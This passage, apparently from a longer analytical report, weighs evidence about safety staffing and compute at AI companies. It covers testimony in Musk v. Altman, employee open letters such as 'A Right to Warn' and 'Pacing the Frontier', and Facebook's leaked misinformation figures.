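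Both team closures had been reported before the testimony. The Mendocino Voice dates them to the end of 2024, but Fortune (2024) reported the end of the Superalignment team in May, about seven months earlier. Either Campbell misremembered or the reporter conflated the two events, and only the official transcript would show which. Most people learn about sworn testimony from summaries like this one, which witnesses don't swear to.

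Campbell testified that about half the team left OpenAI instead of taking another job there, according to Sarkariforms, which reposted a Business Insider report. Her testimony is useful because Brundage had left it unclear where most of his staff would go. A member of the team would know who had stayed, and OpenAI's personnel files could confirm it. OpenAI therefore probably lost staff when it closed the team, though it is still unclear whether those who stayed continued the same research.

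In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as Microsoft supplied. They were presumably trying to show that the commercial deals Musk objected to also paid for the mission. Campbell said that commercial products needed the compute, but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Her answer is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Superalignment was short of compute. If research on controlling advanced AI needs many chips, someone has to pay for them. Altman made a similar argument when he testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He has a point about raising money, but that doesn't show how much of the money reached safety teams.

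In testimony more helpful to OpenAI, Campbell said that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes Business Insider at length. Nothing in the article suggests that she had inside knowledge of xAI, although her opinion fits what its former employees have said. Her opinion hurts Musk more than it helps OpenAI, because a company can be more careful than xAI and still give safety work too few resources.

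### The former directors and Murati

Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. Jurors watched parts of McCauley's deposition, her recorded pretrial testimony. She said the directors had real doubts about trusting what Altman told them. She also described a "culture of lying" in which Altman allegedly misled others about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, needed an internal safety review.

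Toner testified that the directors were concerned about Altman's leadership and his dealings with investors, and that they suspected him of misrepresenting what other people had said. The safety of ChatGPT was not their main worry, she said. Her testimony supports Zvi Mowshowitz's earlier argument in *OpenAI #12* that it was false to explain the dismissal as a dispute over AI safety. The dismissal is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI gave safety too few resources.

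Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, also testified by recording. She said Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her. She might have been the trial's best witness on resources, because Kahn's sources said she had taken part in decisions about Superalignment's requests for compute. Khaleej Times' account of her testimony includes nothing about resources. A sworn answer about whether she told Leike that the 20% promise was unrealistic would have been much more useful to an outsider than her opinion of Altman's character.

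The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo came up again when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on how nonprofits should behave. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was only explaining what would follow if Molo proved his facts, so his answer does not confirm that OpenAI skipped the review.

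### GPT-4 in India

One specific allegation, made nearly two years before the trial, is that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 before the Deployment Safety Board had approved it. Microsoft and OpenAI ran this board together, and Microsoft says they established its processes in 2021 to review models before release. The allegation is about a skipped review rather than a shortage of staff or time, but it shows what can happen when a company denies an insider's second-hand claim.

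Kokotajlo made the claim in June 2024, in a New York Times article that NZ Herald reprinted. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, and that someone had told him Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. He also said the board later heard that Bing was behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, replied that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called this Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" in the Times article and noted the denial. Readers had only a secondhand account and a denial from the company that ran the test.

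Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The hearsay was therefore right about the model, but the confirmation, as Madhyamam reports it, does not cover the missing approval. Madhyamam dates the confirmation to after the New Yorker's article of April 2026, though it may have come earlier. Shaw may have made an honest mistake in denying the tests, by confusing them with earlier ones. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models".

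| Who | What they said | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Microsoft tested the model without approval | Someone told him |
| Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher | The incident was "kind of completely ignored" | He worked at OpenAI, but his part in the matter is unclear |
| McCauley | Altman did not mention the test at a board meeting | She apparently attended, and heard about the test informally afterwards |
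| Microsoft | First that it used no OpenAI model, then that it used GPT-4 | It ran the test |

McCauley's deposition also covered a test in India. Sarkariforms' repost identifies the model tested as GPT-4 Turbo, which can't be right because OpenAI didn't release that version until November 2023. The report may have merged the India test with the separate allegation about GPT-4 Turbo.

She knows first-hand what Altman left out of the meeting. His silence was deceptive only if he knew about the test, and the published accounts leave room for doubt about that. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, lists the India test among the things he failed to tell the board. Madhyamam writes that OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the test at the time, but also that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against it, so someone at OpenAI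 must have known of the plan.

Toner's discovery about other GPT-4 features is stronger evidence against Altman. By Hagey's account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors heard Altman's statement themselves, and anyone with the committee's files could check it.

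An email telling Altman about the India test before the board meeting would settle what he knew, but after two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" of any kind in the trial. Microsoft was also a defendant and its staff testified, but the Microsoft vice president's deposition that Slashdot describes was about cloud computing deals.

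### Witnesses called by a rival

Musk stood to gain from damage to OpenAI because xAI competes with it. *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued he was suing to slow down a rival, which he denied. Musk's lawyers also chose which critics the jury would hear, and they had no reason to call a former employee who thought safety teams had plenty of chips.

The witnesses' interests varied. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board was extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling it. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Toner and McCauley had reason to defend their decision to dismiss Altman, and Murati now has an AI company of her own. Campbell had the least obvious motive. She had even signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return, because she feared OpenAI's employees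 would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

Several witnesses also said things that were awkward for Musk or for themselves. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. Toner passed up a chance to present the dismissal as a stand for AI safety. This makes it less likely that the witnesses were simply repeating Musk's case, but anything they heard from others is still second-hand.

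OpenAI's side also had an interested witness in Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, who works on the safe deployment of advanced AI. He testified about the 2018 meeting where Musk said goodbye to the staff, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. An OpenAI employee, apparently Achiam, said Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). TagTeam's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk also admitted he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. This testimony undermines Musk as a champion of safety, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's safety teams had enough staff and chips.

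Altman, like his critics, testified under oath, so the oath alone is no reason to believe one side over the other. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. Tech Brew reported that his lawyers accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

### The verdict and what the trial added

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

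Fortune noted that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk had himself behaved badly by hiring away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued in its defence. Neither the jury nor the judge decided anything about safety staff, compute or testing time.

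The ruling that Musk sued too late doesn't count against the safety witnesses either. He had three years to sue and did so in 2024. The India test, Altman's dismissal and the closure of the two teams all happened in 2022 or later, so they can't be the events he waited too long to sue over.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) observed that the criticisms of the two men were not new, and neither was most of the testimony about safety. Nobody doubted that OpenAI had closed the two teams, so Campbell's confirming it under oath added little. The oath mattered more for testimony about Altman's candour, because Murati and the former directors took a legal risk by repeating under their own names what the press had reported for years. That risk makes deliberate invention less likely, but how to judge the India episode still depends on what Altman knew.

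The testimony added two figures on resources that outsiders could use. Campbell estimated that half her team left, and Kolter put the number of safety staff at about 200. Musk's lawyers could have asked for the Superalignment team's compute budgets before the trial, but they hardly needed them to argue that a charity had turned into a business.

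## Open letters by AI company employees

Rosie Campbell signed the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return. She later told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that she had signed because she thought OpenAI would otherwise fall apart, a reason nobody could have learned from her signature.

A signature on an open letter can mean at least three things. The signer may know first-hand that a statement in the letter is true. She may agree with the letter's demands, which takes no inside knowledge. Or she may be showing loyalty to a leader or her colleagues. Her signature counts as testimony only if she has first-hand knowledge, and readers can rarely tell from a list of names which signers do.

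### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees.

| Employer | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

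No current OpenAI employee signed the letter by name. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that those who signed anonymously feared retaliation.

The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would stop using contracts or vested pay to suppress criticism about risks. They would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would let staff criticise them openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. And they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

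The letter says that companies hold private information about "the adequacy of their protective measures", but it doesn't say that any team was short of staff or chips. It is good evidence for its firmest factual claim, that broad confidentiality agreements kept the signers from voicing their concerns, because each signer could know this from their own contract. OpenAI's leaked exit agreements had also just shown how restrictive such terms could be.

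Platformer found the charges thin and suggested that the same agreements might be the reason. That is plausible, but it does little to help a reader judge them, because an employee could have signed the letter whether they knew of a starved safety team or of nothing specific.

Kokotajlo went further in his interview with the Times. He said he told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources on guarding against risks. According to Kokotajlo, Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. This is closer to a claim about resources, and Kokotajlo took part in the conversation he describes. The other 12 signers did not put their names to this claim, though a reader who sees the interview and the letter in one article could easily attribute it to all of them.

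OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record, agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and already gave staff ways to raise concerns, such as an anonymous integrity hotline. The signers had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation, so the hotline met at most part of one demand.

Even if a company had fully accepted the letter, an employee might not have been free to publish a safety team's compute budget. The company could call the budget a trade secret, which the third principle protects. The fourth principle would have helped only if the company had no proper anonymous process or that process had failed.

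### The letter demanding Altman's return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Monday, more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed a letter to the directors, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported 738 signatures by 5:10 that afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 employees had signed, or 97% of staff, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

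The OpenAI employees who signed the letter called the directors incapable of overseeing the company. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft unless the whole board stepped down and Altman and Brockman came back. Most headlines reported this as a threat to quit, but the word "may" meant that signing didn't commit anyone to leaving. Sohail reports in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* that current and former employees later told Business Insider the threat had been a bluff. Microsoft had promised to match OpenAI employees' pay, but only verbally.

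The letter makes one specific factual allegation. It says the directors told OpenAI's leadership team that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". People on the leadership team could vouch for that, but it was hearsay for nearly all the other signatories, so the 747 signatures made the allegation no more reliable than the word of the few who had heard the remark.

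The signers also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The deal was due to close in early December, but the investors had not yet wired the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Sohail relays that a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years. One employee said Altman was not the best chief executive, but millions of dollars were at stake.

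Some employees told Business Insider that they felt pressure to sign the letter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who didn't sign, also recalled pressure, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter didn't demand an independent replacement. That objection is debatable, since the letter asked for two new "lead independent directors".

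Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave her explanation on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She said staff had heard of only two outcomes, Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the destruction of the company. She also said some wanted the money from the share sale, some loved their teams, and some feared Altman would retaliate if he came back. Toner had reason to play down a letter that called her incompetent, and as a director she knew only second-hand what staff were telling each other. But Campbell's testimony supports her on the fear of collapse, and Business Insider's sources support her on the money.

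Employees were more likely to suffer for not signing this letter than for signing it, whereas whistleblowers usually suffer for speaking out. Once 700 people had signed, another signature added almost nothing to the threat, but anyone who hadn't signed stood out. On Monday night, at most 23 employees still hadn't signed. Mowshowitz writes that many of those who didn't sign were gone six months later, though he says they may have left because they disliked the company's direction.

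The 97% who signed did not necessarily trust Altman. Sutskever signed three days after voting to dismiss him. Murati also signed, as InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* noted. She later testified that Altman had sometimes deceived her. Platformer interpreted the revolt as a sign that most staff preferred to work at a more traditional startup, but that wasn't Campbell's reason.

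### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Of these, 867 signed by name and 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total reached 1,324 in the count the software developer Simon Willison quoted in early August. It was 1,386 when Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, cited it in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces.

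The signers asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools the world could use to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to make a future slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter does not cover the size of safety teams, their compute or their testing time.

The letter says that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Some signers were well placed to know what their companies believed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The list also includes people with no special access, such as a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

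Mowshowitz records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. This support makes the demand more likely to have an effect, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence of the signer's courage, because employees rarely get into trouble for agreeing with their employer. The 267 signers who withheld their names may have feared retaliation, or may just not have wanted the attention.

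Seventy signers had left comments by the end of launch day, and they disagreed about a lot. An engineer at Anthropic wrote that the pace of progress was not yet dangerous. A manager at the same company thought there was "nothing to lose" from slowing down together. An OpenAI robotics employee wanted the United States to keep its lead, while a Google researcher warned that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. Mowshowitz inferred from the letter that many employees are "terrified", and some clearly are, but the word doesn't describe everyone who signed.

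A few comments concern resources. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. This is an insider's observation about time, but he gave no dates or numbers. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work each month and that progress had sped up significantly. A project manager at Meta gave a staffing figure, fewer than 10,000 people worldwide working full-time on AI's risks, but he can't have learned that from his job at Meta.

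### What share of staff signed

Wang's "guesstimate" was that the 1,386 signers made up about 8–10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. She did not give the total number of employees, but her percentages imply roughly 13,900 to 17,300.

Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask, who on the evening of launch day divided each company's signatures by the number of people LinkedIn showed there. The result depends heavily on the source of the headcount.

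| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 on LinkedIn | 9.8% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 on LinkedIn | 1.9% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 on LinkedIn | 3.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | About 4,500, by The Information's figure | 7.8% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 on LinkedIn | 4.2% |

LinkedIn shows more than twice as many people at OpenAI as The Information reported for the same month, probably because it includes contractors and outdated profiles. Trask labelled the Google row "Google / DeepMind". Its headcount of 10,219 is far too low for the whole of Google, but the signers include people from other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud. If 10,219 is the right headcount for DeepMind, then less than 1.9% of DeepMind's own staff signed.

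If Trask's denominators are correct, Wang's range is too high for the industry, because even 1,386 signers would be only 5.3% of 26,259, and some of them worked at companies Trask left out. The range is more believable for OpenAI alone. In their letter, the three dismissed researchers counted 394 OpenAI staff who had signed a petition on pacing, presumably this one, or 8.8% of 4,500.

None of these shares measures how many employees agree with the letter, because some who agreed will have missed it or kept quiet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* rightly put more weight on who had signed than on how many had.

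### Why signatures are not independent observations

People sign open letters because a friend sends them the link, or because they see a name they respect near the top. Colleagues also tend to make the same mistakes, as the six engineers with the faulty dashboard did in Section 1.

Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. Imagine that a letter gave a figure for a safety team's share of compute, and that every signer had estimated the figure before agreeing to it. Let *n* be the number of signers and *r* the correlation between any two signers' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If all the estimates are equally good, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

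effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

| Signers | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 747 | 88 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,386 | 93 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between signers' judgments is *r*, a letter is equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent signers, however many people sign it. With a correlation of 0.1, going from 13 signers to 1,386 adds the equivalent of only four independent signers. Nobody has measured *r* for staff at an AI company, but it is unlikely to be close to zero among colleagues who share offices and chat channels.

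The formula applies to questions of fact. If a letter only makes a demand, each signature shows that one more person is willing to support it, regardless of who persuaded them. But the November 2023 letter shows that people may support a demand for reasons that have little to do with the letter's text.

### How organisers check anonymous signers

An anonymous signature usually appears as the word "Anonymous" with an employer's name. Readers can't check it, so they depend on the organisers. Organisers often email a link to the signer's work address and count the signature only if the person opens it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has built a system like this. This method keeps out pranksters, and if each employee has only one address, it also stops people from signing more than once.

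When organisers verify signatories by work email, the employer might see the message because it runs the email system. Signatories who fear retaliation may prefer to show a staff badge or payslip to an organiser they trust, or to have a colleague vouch for them. Former employees have no work address, so they need some other proof.

*A Right to Warn* doesn't explain how its organisers checked the six anonymous signers. The group was small, so its members probably knew one another. The Times reported that the group included nine current and former OpenAI employees, two fewer than the letter lists, perhaps because two people signed late.

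These checks establish where a signer works, but not what they know. An anonymous "OpenAI" signature could belong to the person who allocates the chips or to someone in sales. If a letter alleged a specific shortage, organisers could make anonymous signatures far more useful by publishing how many signers worked on the affected team and how many had seen the budget.

### Why the wording gets softer

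An organiser who wants many signatures has to remove whatever potential signers object to. Suppose 1,000 people would sign a demand that makes no specific claims, and a fifth of the remaining signers drop out with each claim added. After five claims, about 330 would still sign.

Mowshowitz admired "Pacing the Frontier" and thinks its drafters made this trade well. They wrote about "pacing" rather than a pause, asked for preparation rather than action, and left the worst dangers unstated. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the result "softpedaling". He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it.

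Facts about resources are the most likely to be lost in this process. Anyone can agree that society may need more time, but only people who have seen a team's compute budget can honestly vouch for its size. If 25 people have seen it, a letter that states the figure can have at most 25 first-hand signers. An organiser who wants 1,000 names will leave the figure out, even if some signers know it. The absence of resource claims from a large letter is therefore very weak evidence that safety teams had what they needed.

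### When a letter is strong evidence

A letter is strong evidence about resources when many current employees, at some personal sacrifice, assert one specific fact they could observe. For example, 18 of the 25 people on a safety team might sign this sentence under their own names: "From 1 March to 30 June, our team never had more than 400 chips."

Suppose 18 current employees of an AI company signed a letter about how few resources its safety work gets, and only 25 people there were in a position to know. Their managers could punish them, and a single usage log could prove them wrong, so they would be unlikely to sign unless they believed the claim. Current staff also know the present situation and, unlike former staff, aren't a group of people who chose to leave. The share who signed should be calculated from the 25 who could have known, which gives 72%. That would be much stronger evidence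 about safety resources than 1,386 signatures from people across the industry, even though the 18 might all have relied on the same dashboard.

If the seven who didn't sign the letter stayed silent, fear would be enough to explain it. But if several of them wrote publicly that the team had 2,000 chips, a reader would have to ask what each side had counted.

The sentence about 400 chips would probably also breach the confidentiality terms in the signers' contracts. They could have it checked and published anonymously, but the company could then dismiss it more easily. To publish it under their own names without risking their jobs, they would need something like the protection that *A Right to Warn* requested in its fourth principle.

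## Facebook's integrity and security teams

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook until May 2021, copied thousands of pages of the company's internal research and leaked them to the Wall Street Journal, according to Fortune (2021). Her lawyers disclosed documents to the SEC and, with redactions, to Congress. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* explains that 17 American news organisations then reviewed the redacted copies. Haugen gave her name on 3 October in an interview on CBS's 60 Minutes.

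Hitzig compared OpenAI with Facebook because of advertising, but Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, is also useful for judging claims about safety resources because Haugen supported her claims with the company's own documents.

### Civic integrity and counter-espionage

Haugen had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, which dealt with political misinformation and threats to elections. She told 60 Minutes that Facebook dissolved the team soon after the American election of November 2020, as if the danger had passed. Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of integrity, answered that Facebook had merged the team into a larger central one and that its work continued. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (September 2021) had also said that the company embedded safety teams in product groups to deal with problems "during our product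 development process, not after it". OpenAI argued much the same when it reorganised its own safety teams.

Both sides therefore agree that the separate team ended, but neither said how many of its members still worked full-time on elections a few months later.

Haugen also linked the closure to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Before the broadcast, Facebook warned staff in a memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that the programme would probably blame the company for relaxing its election measures too soon. Facebook officials said they had always expected the difficulties to last until the inauguration, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Even if Haugen is right about the team, more staff might not have prevented any violence.

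She made her most specific claim about understaffing two days after the broadcast, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. She said that her last team at Facebook, which worked on counter-espionage, could handle only a third of the cases it knew about. She also said the shortage discouraged people from building better detection tools, because those would have found more cases.

She saw this backlog herself, and the team's case files could confirm it. But the one-third figure measures workload rather than staffing. If a team handles 30 of the 90 cases it knows about and a new tool raises the number of known cases to 300, its share drops to a tenth even though nobody has left. Facebook doesn't seem to have published caseload figures to check her account against.

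The documents themselves show other shortages. One from 2021 warned that Facebook had very few moderators for the Arabic dialects of Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Libya, according to NZ Herald. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) reported that local fact-checking organisations were frustrated by a lack of staff and technical resources, and that Facebook hadn't deployed some of its detection software in Ethiopia. BSR, a consultancy that Meta had hired to review its conduct during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, lent some support to the warning about Arabic when it reported in 2022 that Arabic posts may not have reached reviewers who understood the dialect. That could reflect how Meta assigned posts as well as a shortage of reviewers.

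### The 13% share

The most quoted figure from the leak is that only 13% of Facebook's effort against misinformation went to countries outside the United States, but those who quote it disagree about what the 13% is a share of.

The Journal's figures measured hours of work. According to Business Insider's summary of its report, employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, including 2.8 million hours on content posted in the United States. NZ Herald described the split between the United States and other countries as 87% and 13% of Facebook's budget for developing software to detect misinformation. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), which grades technology companies on human rights, wrote of 87% of the "budget for combating misinformation", which most readers would take to mean money.

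The New York Times' wording probably explains the confusion. It described a "budget for time spent on classifying misinformation", so Facebook seems to have been budgeting hours of work. "Hours" and "budget" could then both be accurate, but it would be a mistake to read the 13% as a share of dollars. The Post's figures, 84% for the United States and 16% for the "Rest of World", came from a 2020 summary and may cover a different period or a slightly different set of tasks. "Rest of World" included France as well as India, so poorer countries got less than 16%.

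Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, objected in the New York Times that the figures were incomplete because they left out the outside fact-checkers who work with the company, most of them in other countries. This is a proper answer because it identifies a specific omission, but Stone didn't say how much including the fact-checkers would change the result.

A rough calculation suggests that counting fact-checkers' hours abroad would not close the gap with the United States. Work outside the United States took about 400,000 hours. To match the American total, fact-checkers abroad would have had to add 2.4 million hours, or about 1,200 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours a year. Facebook had a little over 80 fact-checking partners at the time. Even if all of them had been abroad, each would have needed about 15 people working full-time on Facebook posts, and some of these organisations were complaining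 that they had too few staff.

About 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States. If they got 13% of the hours, Facebook spent roughly 60 times as many hours per American user as per user elsewhere. Part of that gap may have been temporary, since 2020 was an American election year with an unusual amount of false content about voting. A figure for 2019 or 2021 would show how much of it was temporary.

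The Journal also reported that Facebook spent almost three times as many hours outside the United States on "brand safety", which includes keeping ads away from content that advertisers dislike. That is harder for Facebook to explain, because neither the American election nor a general shortage of staff abroad accounts for it.

### The 40,000 people and $13 billion

A week after the Journal began publishing, Facebook announced that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them, as Wagner (2021) reported in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*. Facebook (2021) put the number of people in 2016 at 10,000. The 40,000 include outside contractors who moderate content, according to Arise News' *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016*.

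If Facebook counted the same way both times, this is a real increase, since the number of people quadrupled while the number of users grew by a little over half. The spending looks less impressive next to Facebook's revenue. The $13 billion was about 4% of the roughly $308 billion the company took in from 2017 to the middle of 2021.

The totals don't contradict the leaked share, though, because they measure something much broader. The table converts the Journal's hours into full-time jobs and compares them with Facebook's headcount. The percentages are approximate because the hours are from 2020 and the headcount is from 2021.

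| Group | Full-time jobs | Share of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone Facebook counted under safety and security | 40,000 (people) | 100% |
| Work on misinformation | 1,600 | 4% |
| Of this, on content from the United States | 1,400 | 3.5% |
| Of this, on content from elsewhere | 200 | 0.5% |

Facebook could truthfully say that it had 40,000 people working on safety and security while the equivalent of only 200 dealt with misinformation for 90% of its users. It could also have hired thousands of moderators in the same months that it broke up its civic integrity team and left its counter-espionage team with a backlog. OpenAI's 20% figure presents the same difficulty, but in Facebook's case outsiders have a document showing what one of the figures measured.

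### How a leaker's choice can mislead

Haugen couldn't have known from her own job how many hours the whole company spent on misinformation. The documents let her report a figure that other employees had compiled for their managers before she had any public quarrel with Facebook. Reporters could also check her claims against the documents.

Facebook mostly disputed what the documents meant rather than whether they were real. According to CNN, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg suggested in a statement that Haugen's side had cherry-picked them. The Logic quotes the company's complaint about "a curated selection out of millions of documents".

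The complaint has some merit even when every page is genuine. Suppose a company's staff write 1,000 memos in a year about whether their teams have enough people, and 100 of them describe shortages. A leaker who copies 50 of those 100 gives reporters 50 authentic memos describing shortages. The leak could look the same if 900 of the 1,000 memos had described shortages, so the number of leaked memos is weak evidence of how common the problem was. Reporters then select from the leaked pages, and will probably prefer the most alarming ones.

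A leaker can distort a document by cutting it short. 60 Minutes quoted an internal study estimating that Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate on the platform, "despite being the best in the world at it", as Slashdot's extract shows. Without the last clause, the sentence would sound much worse for Facebook. Neither version shows whether Facebook put enough resources into this work, since a company may miss hate speech because it has too few staff or because its software can't recognise it.

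A table that breaks down a total is much harder to distort by selective leaking than a collection of complaints. Whoever leaked the 2020 hours could not have removed the American or foreign hours without making the percentage wrong. The leaker could still have picked an unusual year, and the table's compiler had already excluded outside fact-checkers. Facebook could have answered both objections by publishing the same table for several years with the fact-checkers included. It published two of the leaked research presentations on teenagers with its own annotations, but apparently never published a fuller table of the hours.

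### From the leak to the courts

Haugen's lawyers framed her complaints to the SEC as being about misleading investors, because that is what the agency polices. Whistleblower Aid, the group representing her, filed ten of them anonymously, according to *2021 Facebook leak*. Common Dreams (2022) reported more complaints in February 2022, about misinformation on climate change and Covid-19. The SEC has apparently announced no finding on any of them.

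The largest legal test came from the states. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that attorneys general began investigating after newspaper reports, the first of them in the Journal in 2021. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, accusing it of designing features that addict children and hiding the harm. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 before Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's case against OpenAI.

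The states relied heavily on Meta's internal messages and studies, and the company's lawyer replied that they were taking material out of context, according to NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). Zuckerberg made the same argument in 2021, but a court is a better place to test it, because the states could demand documents that no leaker had chosen and Meta could show the jury whatever context it thought was missing.

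Eight days later Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, which ended the trial before Zuckerberg testified. The terms Ortutay lists include daily time limits for children, age checks and fewer notifications during school hours. None of them sets a minimum number of safety staff. The settlement also left undecided whether the allegations were true. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles had already found against Meta in March (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026), but those cases were about harm to young users rather than the size of any team.

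One record from the states' litigation does concern resources. Massachusetts alleged in its own complaint that Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, emailed Zuckerberg in August 2021 to ask for more investment in users' wellbeing, and that Zuckerberg didn't respond for months. Clegg was defending Facebook in public at the time, so he had no wish to give its critics evidence. His email supports the general claim that executives knew some safety work was understaffed. It isn't evidence for or against Haugen's claims about counter-espionage, civic integrity or misinformation abroad, and no court or regulator seems to have ruled on those by December 2026.

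### Baig's ten engineers

Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025, alleging that he had been fired for reporting security failures. According to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation*, he told executives in August and September 2022 that WhatsApp had only 10 engineers focused on security, while companies of comparable size usually had close to 200 or more. He also alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that about 100,000 users a day were losing control of their accounts.

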